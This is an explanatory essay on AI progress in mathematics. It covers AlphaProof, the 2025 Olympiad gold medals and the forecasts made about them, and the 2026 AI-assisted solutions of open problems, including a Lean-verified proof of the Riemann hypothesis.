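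AlphaProof became a component of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for research problems. The full version combines AlphaProof with language models that write and rate proof outlines, while a basic version uses only a language model with Lean. According to Moalla and colleagues, the basic version can solve more problems for the same money if it makes enough attempts. However, the full version kept an advantage on one open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which all 16 of Moalla and colleagues' own attempts failed.

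The tree search that AlphaProof inherited from AlphaGo therefore turned out to be unnecessary for most of these problems. Reinforcement learning may still be essential, since language models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 used large amounts of it to learn to reason.

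## Olympiad gold in 2025 and the forecasts made about it

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score on that year's Olympiad. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without Lean. Two systems that write formal proofs, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also solved enough problems for gold. Several groups of forecasters had estimated the probability of this event years earlier, and nearly all of them had thought it unlikely.

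### Conditions and marking

Contestants sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July on the Sunshine Coast in Australia. The OpenAI and Google models each solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42. The gold threshold was also 35, so losing one more point would have meant silver.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, and no tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists hired by OpenAI marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

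Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe similar conditions for Google's model. It worked from the official problem statements within the contest's time limit. Google gave it a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems and put general hints on Olympiad problems in its instructions. IMO coordinators, who mark the contestants' scripts, graded its proofs.

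| System | Problems solved | Proofs written in | Problem statements | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 4 | Formal languages | Translated by hand | Computer, then two mathematicians |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | 5 | English | Official text | Three former medallists |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 5 | English | Official text | IMO coordinators |
| Aristotle (2025) | 5 | Lean, plus a geometry program | Translated by hand | Computer |

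The public models of the time were much weaker. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the website MathArena gave the same problems to five of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none produced a completely correct solution.

### The dispute over the announcements

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, just after the closing ceremony and before the party, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google waited until Monday. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, had heard that Google's publicity department caused the delay, but corrected this after Hassabis said that the IMO's board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim.

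Some of the coordinators who mark the contest objected to how the companies behaved. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops at the closing party and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from national team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. No formal agreement governed how AI systems took part.

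*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by another person involved in the marking, described claims of official grading as "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is different from going through the contest's own channels. It also criticized the press for covering the companies instead of the students, and called for an outside arbiter to set and publish the conditions for any future test.

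Joseph Myers, one of the judges of AlphaProof's proofs in 2024, had anticipated this problem. In a Lean community (2025) discussion on 28 June, he pointed out that a fair comparison requires the marking schemes used for the students' scripts, which are not public. He thought companies should already have asked the organisers to arrange for coordinators to mark the AI scripts after the students'.

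Google had the stronger case for calling its marks official. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 and said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". But the IMO's review covered only the answers, not the model or the process that produced them, so outsiders have only the companies' word for the time limits, the amount of computing and the number of attempts. The complaints were mostly about conduct and labels, and neither of these two markers pointed to an error in the proofs.

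### How the models differ from AlphaProof

A general language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, and learns mathematics in the process. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to reason. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning on a problem, and if the result is good, it receives a reward and training makes that reasoning more likely in future.

Rewards are easy to assign when a problem has a short answer. In the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can check instantly. An Olympiad proof runs to several pages, and experts may need hours to mark it. AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, whose checker supplied the reward. OpenAI developed new methods for learning on tasks that are hard to verify, but has not explained them in detail.

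AlphaProof also began with human text, but its later training examples were nearly all Lean proofs, and it could only write Lean. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers said they chose ordinary language because much more of the world can be approached that way than can be formalized. The core team of three made its final push in about two months, though it relied on OpenAI's existing models and training systems.

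The model could also work for hours, whereas o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had worked for seconds. On problem 6, after much computing, the newer model replied that it had no answer. Noam Brown, one of the three, considered this an advance, because mathematicians had complained that earlier models gave convincing but wrong proofs that took a long time to check.

### Was the Gemini approach inspired by AlphaGo?

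In his article for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis wrote that Gemini had reached gold "using an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He gave no technical details, so the claim has to be checked against what Google disclosed in 2025.

AlphaGo and Gemini both learned from human examples and then improved through reinforcement learning, and both consider several possibilities before committing to one. Luong and Lockhart call Gemini's version of this "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and can combine them. They list Aja Huang, who worked on AlphaGo, among the main contributors.

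The resemblance is weaker in the details. AlphaGo's tree search scored each position it reached and kept returning to the best ones. Google has not said whether Gemini's parallel thinking uses a search tree or this kind of scoring. Its 2025 announcement mentions neither AlphaGo nor self-play, and the collection of solutions and the hints gave Gemini a kind of human help that AlphaGo Zero did not have.

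Hassabis's statement is therefore fair if it means that reinforcement learning and extra thinking time both helped, but there is no public evidence that Gemini learned through anything like self-play. That reading would fit OpenAI's model equally well, yet OpenAI presented its model as a break with game-playing programs. Brown contrasted it with the systems for Go, poker and other games that researchers spend years building for a single task.

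Games did influence OpenAI's work in another way. Brown had built poker programs, and Sequoia's interviewer recalled that before joining OpenAI, Brown was already citing results from games to argue for letting models think for hours. The model also used several agents in parallel, but Brown declined to say how.

### Aristotle

Of the 2025 gold-medal systems with a published design, Aristotle has the most in common with AlphaZero. The Harmonic team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a search over Lean tactics guided by a language model with more than 200 billion weights. The model suggests tactics and estimates how promising each goal is. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle works on the hardest subgoal first. It can also try to prove a goal's negation to rule out false goals.

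The model trains by expert iteration, and during the contest it also trained on its attempts at the problem it was working on, much as AlphaProof had. Unlike AlphaProof, it reasons in ordinary language before choosing a tactic and writes comments for itself as it goes.

A second part of the system plans the whole proof:

1. The model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are small intermediate results, each with a short proof.
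3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean rejects.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that worked, writes new ones and tries again.

Problem 4, about infinite sequences of whole numbers, shows why the Lean stage is useful. One of Aristotle's draft proofs confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. The system repaired the error while translating the argument into Lean, though a person marking the prose version might have missed it.

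Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, and Aristotle translated its own lemmas. Aristotle proved four problems in Lean and the geometry problem with a separate program based on AlphaGeometry. Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs and revised them until Lean accepted them, without step-by-step tree search, so AlphaZero-style search was not the only way to win a gold medal with formal proofs.

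### The MATH contest of 2021

The first dated forecasts concern an easier test, MATH, a collection of school competition problems with short answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The best program at the time solved 6.9% of the problems, and the forecasters expected that to rise to 12.7% by the end of June 2022.

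On the last day, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It scored 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. He had also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, for a separate 2026 forecast, and Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

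Forecasters quickly adjusted their predictions for this benchmark. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also argued about what AlphaGo meant for the speed of AI progress, publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. In November 2021, Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

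Under the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI had to exist before the contest and earn gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano thought a program might get lucky in one of the four years, because some contests include several problems that suit machines and four solutions are sometimes enough for gold. He gave a program only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he considered a purer test.

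He also worked out how much evidence the bet would provide. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (0.16 / 0.08 = 2), which is one bit of evidence in favour of his judgement. If not, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit. The outcome was therefore moderate evidence about who understood the subject better. Christiano expected gold to change his mind on larger questions too, and said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

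The site Manifold hosted a play-money market titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. An early trader bet it down from 58% to 40%. It stood at 69% after AlphaProof's silver in 2024, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and then settled as yes with Christiano's agreement.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem, partly because of how he defined it. In 2025 it was problem 6, which none of the four systems solved. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's definition the hardest problem was problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

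### The 2022 tournament and later forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the 2025 gold medal a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters gave the scores that AI had reached on MATH a probability of 9.3%, and the experts gave them 21.4%.

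Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on the progress of language models, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

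People at OpenAI were doubtful much closer to the event. Wei told Sequoia that in his first week at the company he thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet on gold. A colleague named odds that implied less than a one-third chance, but did not take the bet because he did not want to bet against the team.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was at one point April 2026, with half of the forecasts between February 2025 and March 2028. AI models first won gold close to that median date, in July 2025, but they did not settle the question because it requires an open-source program.

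Some forecasts about mathematics were accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% soon afterwards.

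In this table, the error for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, on which lower is better.

| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2016 | Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2026 | About 24 years late |
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Christiano | 2021 | IMO gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
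| Yudkowsky | 2021 | IMO gold by 2025 | 16% or more | Yes | 0.71 or less |
| Christiano | 2021 | Hardest IMO problem by 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| AI Digest survey | About the start of 2025 | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

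Yudkowsky did best among those who gave a probability for gold, although he still thought it much more likely not to happen.

### The Putnam

Respondents to the 2016 survey had expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone in 33.8 years, later than almost every other milestone. For language models, the Putnam turned out easier than the Olympiad. Wei said OpenAI's model did better on Putnam problems in internal tests because contestants have less time for each one and the problems rely more on knowledge. Contestants have an average of 30 minutes per problem on the Putnam and 90 minutes on the Olympiad.

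By 2026, the simple Lean loop that Moalla and colleagues built around GPT-5.5 had solved every problem in the Putnam benchmark, though the model may have seen some of them in training. A year earlier, a general model had solved five new Olympiad problems, which need more invention. The 2016 respondents were therefore wrong by about 24 years, while the 2022 survey's median forecast of 2027 was nearly right.

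### Why the forecasts were wrong

The MATH forecasters had little to extrapolate from. In 2021 the only published results were low scores from a few tests of older language models. Low scores on such a test can rise suddenly, because a program that makes an arithmetic slip every few lines fails almost every problem, and one that stops making them can solve many. Letting models write out their working also helped a great deal, but nobody had reported MATH results with this method when the contest opened. The FrontierMath forecasters had a better guide in o3's jump to 24%, which came from the same kind of model that would set the later records.

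The superforecasters made their tournament forecasts between about July and October 2022, around the time Minerva appeared. In the first round, before most of them had taken Minerva into account, the top end of their range for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. They raised it afterwards but still thought Olympiad gold very unlikely. It was reasonable to treat the two separately, because MATH is graded only on the final answer while Olympiad markers grade a full proof, but doing so led them to underestimate what the same models could achieve.

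Many people also expected success at the Olympiad to come from programs designed for proof. Christiano wrote his post to mark an OpenAI announcement about formal mathematics, and the commenters mostly discussed which problems would suit a machine. They mentioned inequalities that a Lean tactic could prove in one line, geometry problems that an equation solver could handle, and problems that followed from a theorem already in Lean's library. One former silver medallist described a 2015 exam paper on which a collection of special-purpose solvers might score 35. Hardly anyone discussed a general model writing an essay-style proof.

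Christiano had good reason to be cautious, because few people were working on theorem proving and there was no trend to extend. He expected smooth progress in crowded fields and didn't think theorem proving was one of them. But AI companies were spending heavily on general language models, and much of what made those models better at reasoning also made them better at proof. AlphaProof's silver in 2024 seemed to support the expectation that formal systems would lead, and they did for one year.

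### Whether the Olympiad is still a useful test

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 gold medals were little evidence of progress. It said that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that a result could attract publicity without showing anything new. The argument is fair about difficulty but leaves out reliability. Producing five complete proofs in nine hours is harder than solving one such problem occasionally, and the public models that MathArena tested could not produce even one.

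In the 2026 contest, the loop built by Moalla and colleagues solved all six problems, leaving little room for improvement. A perfect score can't distinguish the strongest systems from one another or show how much harder a problem they could solve. The contest is still a good test of cheap or small models, since its problems are new every year.

In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Wei measures progress by how long a problem takes the best humans. He estimated that models had advanced from solving test problems that take about six seconds to solving ones that take 100 minutes. He estimated that a piece of research takes about 1,500 hours, nearly a thousand times longer, and in 2025 he found that gap intimidating.

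## Research mathematics in 2026 compared with what was forecast

The Olympiad problems that AI models solved to win medals in 2025 already had known solutions. In 2026 the models answered a long series of open questions, starting with minor ones and reaching the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, in November. Over the same months, the proof assistant Lean took over much of the proof checking from human readers.

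### February to May

Around the start of 2026, a mathematician working with a language model usually had to check its work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about a method for finding the lowest point of a function. ChatGPT gave him one wrong proof after another. Ryu kept the correct steps, fed them back and asked again. He had a proof of a simplified case after about 12 hours and the full result a few days later. In January, Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues reported a similar exchange with a Google model. The model proved a simple case, the mathematicians used that proof to sketch the general argument, and the model filled in the details.

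In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. The mathematicians who set the questions had proofs but had not published them, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The entries solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote afterwards that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". However, as in an Olympiad, the entrants knew every question had an answer.

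In April, the amateur Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem 1196, which had been open since the 1960s. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. The question is whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set can be noticeably more than 1 when all its members are very large. The model proved that it cannot. Number theorists had to work through its rough output before the argument was clear.

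On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. Erdős thought that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

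### July to September

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which compute a new point from an old one using only addition and multiplication. One example is (x, y) → (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. This map can also be reversed, because the point (u, v) always comes from (u − v², v). In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed.

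On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found by an AI model. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. By the time Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician, woke up the next morning, the counterexample had already been checked in Lean. This counterexample was easy to check because it only requires calculating the determinant and making three substitutions. Mathew said it would be nice to be able to "tell a story" about why the map works.

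The writer Alberto Romero lists two more conjectures announced to be false that month: the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about 30 years old, and the Maxwell conjecture, which is 153 years old.

OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote formal versions in Lean. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. This sounds like a total, but Willison (2026) took it as the limit for each problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried without success.

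Later in August, Anthropic put online, without announcing it, a Lean proof by Claude of a well-known conjecture in percolation theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Justin Leder, an employee who appears to have published nothing on the subject before, posted it. The theory concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is present with probability p. Below a critical value of p, every connected cluster is finite, and above it an infinite cluster is certain to exist. The conjecture is that no infinite cluster exists at the critical value. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in more than ten, and Claude's proof covers three to ten.

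Claude's proof relies on a 2024 paper in which Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan showed that the conjecture follows from a fairly simple inequality, which Claude proved. Ahmed Bou-Rabee, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, considered the 2024 paper the big breakthrough and thought Claude's part was brilliant but had no substantial new ideas. Kozma withheld judgement until Anthropic published a version that people could read.

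In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. A human mathematician had already proved another of the prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. It reported full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later.

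The model had a result for about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had worked on. Each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. People chose the problems, but it is hard to tell how much else they contributed, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

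About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions shows why the rest needed careful reading. It gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether there is a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release that were also unconfirmed, so an error in either would undermine it.

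The most surprising result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions along the edges of the strip. The model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

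The 7/8 theorem implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this limit to about x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and for that x the two limits are 10^21 and 10^12, ignoring smaller factors. The theorem had a Lean proof, and its nine-line statement used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. OpenAI said the result had not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the others.

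*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions. Tim Santens had thought the 7/8 theorem "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a technique from his own recent work in the solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. He called those solutions deeply creative.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof also covers the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

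The argument comes from a method that Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem, in which finite number systems replace the integers. The method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method is hard to adapt to the integers because repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart there.

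*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's own account of the work, which credits both him and Claude. He had planned to combine two different ideas that worked in a toy setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. They then imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

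Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concluded that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports this for the early stages, when the strategy was his own. It also suggests that an expert working without Claude would not have finished, or at least not nearly so soon. Marcus wrote that Alpöge and Claude worked together for months, but Alpöge's timeline for this proof covers only about six weeks, from one of OpenAI's announcements on 6 October to 16 November.

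Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has a draft of more than 900 pages for a different proof. He says the draft is far from ready.

### Early December

Counterexamples settled two more old questions in the first days of December. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator transforms the vectors of a space, as a matrix does. In a finite-dimensional complex space of at least two dimensions, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself, because every matrix has an eigenvector. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same holds on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, with a subspace in place of the line. Claude constructed an operator for which it fails. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

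On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. These can be matched continuously but not smoothly with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, so every continuous matching has something like a crease. The main result has a Lean proof.

### From an informal argument to a checked proof

AlphaProof could write proofs only in Lean, while OpenAI's and Google's 2025 Olympiad models wrote theirs in English. By August 2026 a single model could find an argument in ordinary language and then formalize it. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that in September Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize the proof since before AlphaProof's silver medal. Claude's version has about 100,000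 lines for each printed page, presumably because the printed proof relies on a lot of earlier theory that Claude also had to formalize.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge published only the formal proof, a Lean version with 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and no comments. He had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

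Nobody needed to read those lines to establish that the theorem was true. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. It is the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people built the library and obtained the same output.
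3. The library proves that statement and not something similar. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem that Alpöge's files prove.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, one day after its release. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buzzard had been waiting for one of the longer comparison runs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks, put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

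*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the full comparison on the short edition, and six checkers accepted it after five hours. A cut to a long prose proof can remove an essential step without anyone noticing, but in Lean the person who makes the cut can run the same test again.

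One model now does both formal and informal work, but a formal proof does not automatically come with an explanation. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems, and its second draft is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part. The opposite problem also remained common, as more than half of OpenAI's October results had a readable paper but no complete formal proof.

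### What the companies have said about training

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much more about the proofs than about the models that found them. For ten of its October proofs, OpenAI released the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Anthropic did not answer Quanta Magazine's questions about the percolation proof, and Alpöge's account describes his work with Claude but not how Anthropic trained it. None of these disclosures mentions self-play.

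Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as writing that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test". This assumes that the model learned from answers a computer could check. That is plausible, because reinforcement learning on such answers had improved earlier reasoning models. But Anthropic has not described the training, so it remains a guess.

Outsiders also can't learn much by testing the public models. Bou-Rabee said he had got "zero mathematically" from Anthropic's consumer model, though it was good at coding and Lean. He thought the company's internal model was far ahead of it.

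### Counting the resolved problems

A list of famous successes may be misleading, since companies announce the problems they solve and rarely mention those they fail to solve. Earlier in the year Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Counting how many problems on a fixed list have been solved partly avoids this bias.

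*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples in the October release, 78 of 372. These counts don't support the idea, easy to believe after July, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. They are weaker evidence of how independently the models worked, because people had solved some of the recent problems with heavy help from AI, as djbinder notes. Also, a problem that many papers mention is not necessarily hard.

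### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which implies that he put his chance of losing below 25%. By February 2026, after First Proof, he expected to lose. The October results easily meet the cost condition. Leech and colleagues considered at least three of them to be at the level of a Fields Medal, but under the terms of the bet, Litt judges the quality.

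| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt | March 2025 | Less than a 25% chance that AI matches the best papers of 2025 by 2030 | Expected to lose by February 2026 |
| Litt | July 2025 | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not on the horizon | Proved 16 months later |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved in the 2040s | Proved four months later |
| Buzzard | July 2026 | AI cannot yet create a delicate 150-page proof | 199-page proof 11 weeks later |
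| Tao | 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2050 | Proved in November 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling by the end of the year | Happened |
| Metaculus | Mid-November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2035 | Proved about a week later |

Buzzard's remark to Fortune was about the present. He explained that a proof of that length has hundreds of steps, and that language models tended to cover the gaps with plausible filler because, unlike human colleagues, they have no reputation to lose by being wrong. He expected Lean to remove this obstacle, and the 199-page proof did come with a Lean version. His diagnosis was reasonable, but the obstacle disappeared within a few months.

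Williams quotes Tao as explaining in March that he expected the Riemann hypothesis to be difficult because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. This is close to what Alpöge describes, since his plan combined two quite different ideas. Tao seems to have been right about what the proof would require but wrong about how soon a person with a machine could supply it.

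The Metaculus dates probably overstate the pessimism of the site's users. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Even Claude, asked after Alpöge's announcement for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, gave 0.05%. It had not considered that someone might be asking because a proof had already been announced.

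After the proof, the price of a bet that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose in at least one market from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new price was an overreaction.

Forecasters made similar errors about AI more broadly. In October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

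### The 2016 milestone

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 43.4 years, or about 2060. Their milestone had several conditions, and the evidence that AI has met them is stronger for some than for others.

To meet the forecast, AI had to "routinely" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Many of the year's results clearly are publishable there, and Quanta Magazine described some of AI's discoveries as on a par with published work even before the results of May to December. AI now produces such results regularly and in large numbers, although it still fails on most of the problems it receives. Its 9% success rate in October was on some 4,000 open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and few mathematicians would meet a stricter standard for "routinely" than that.

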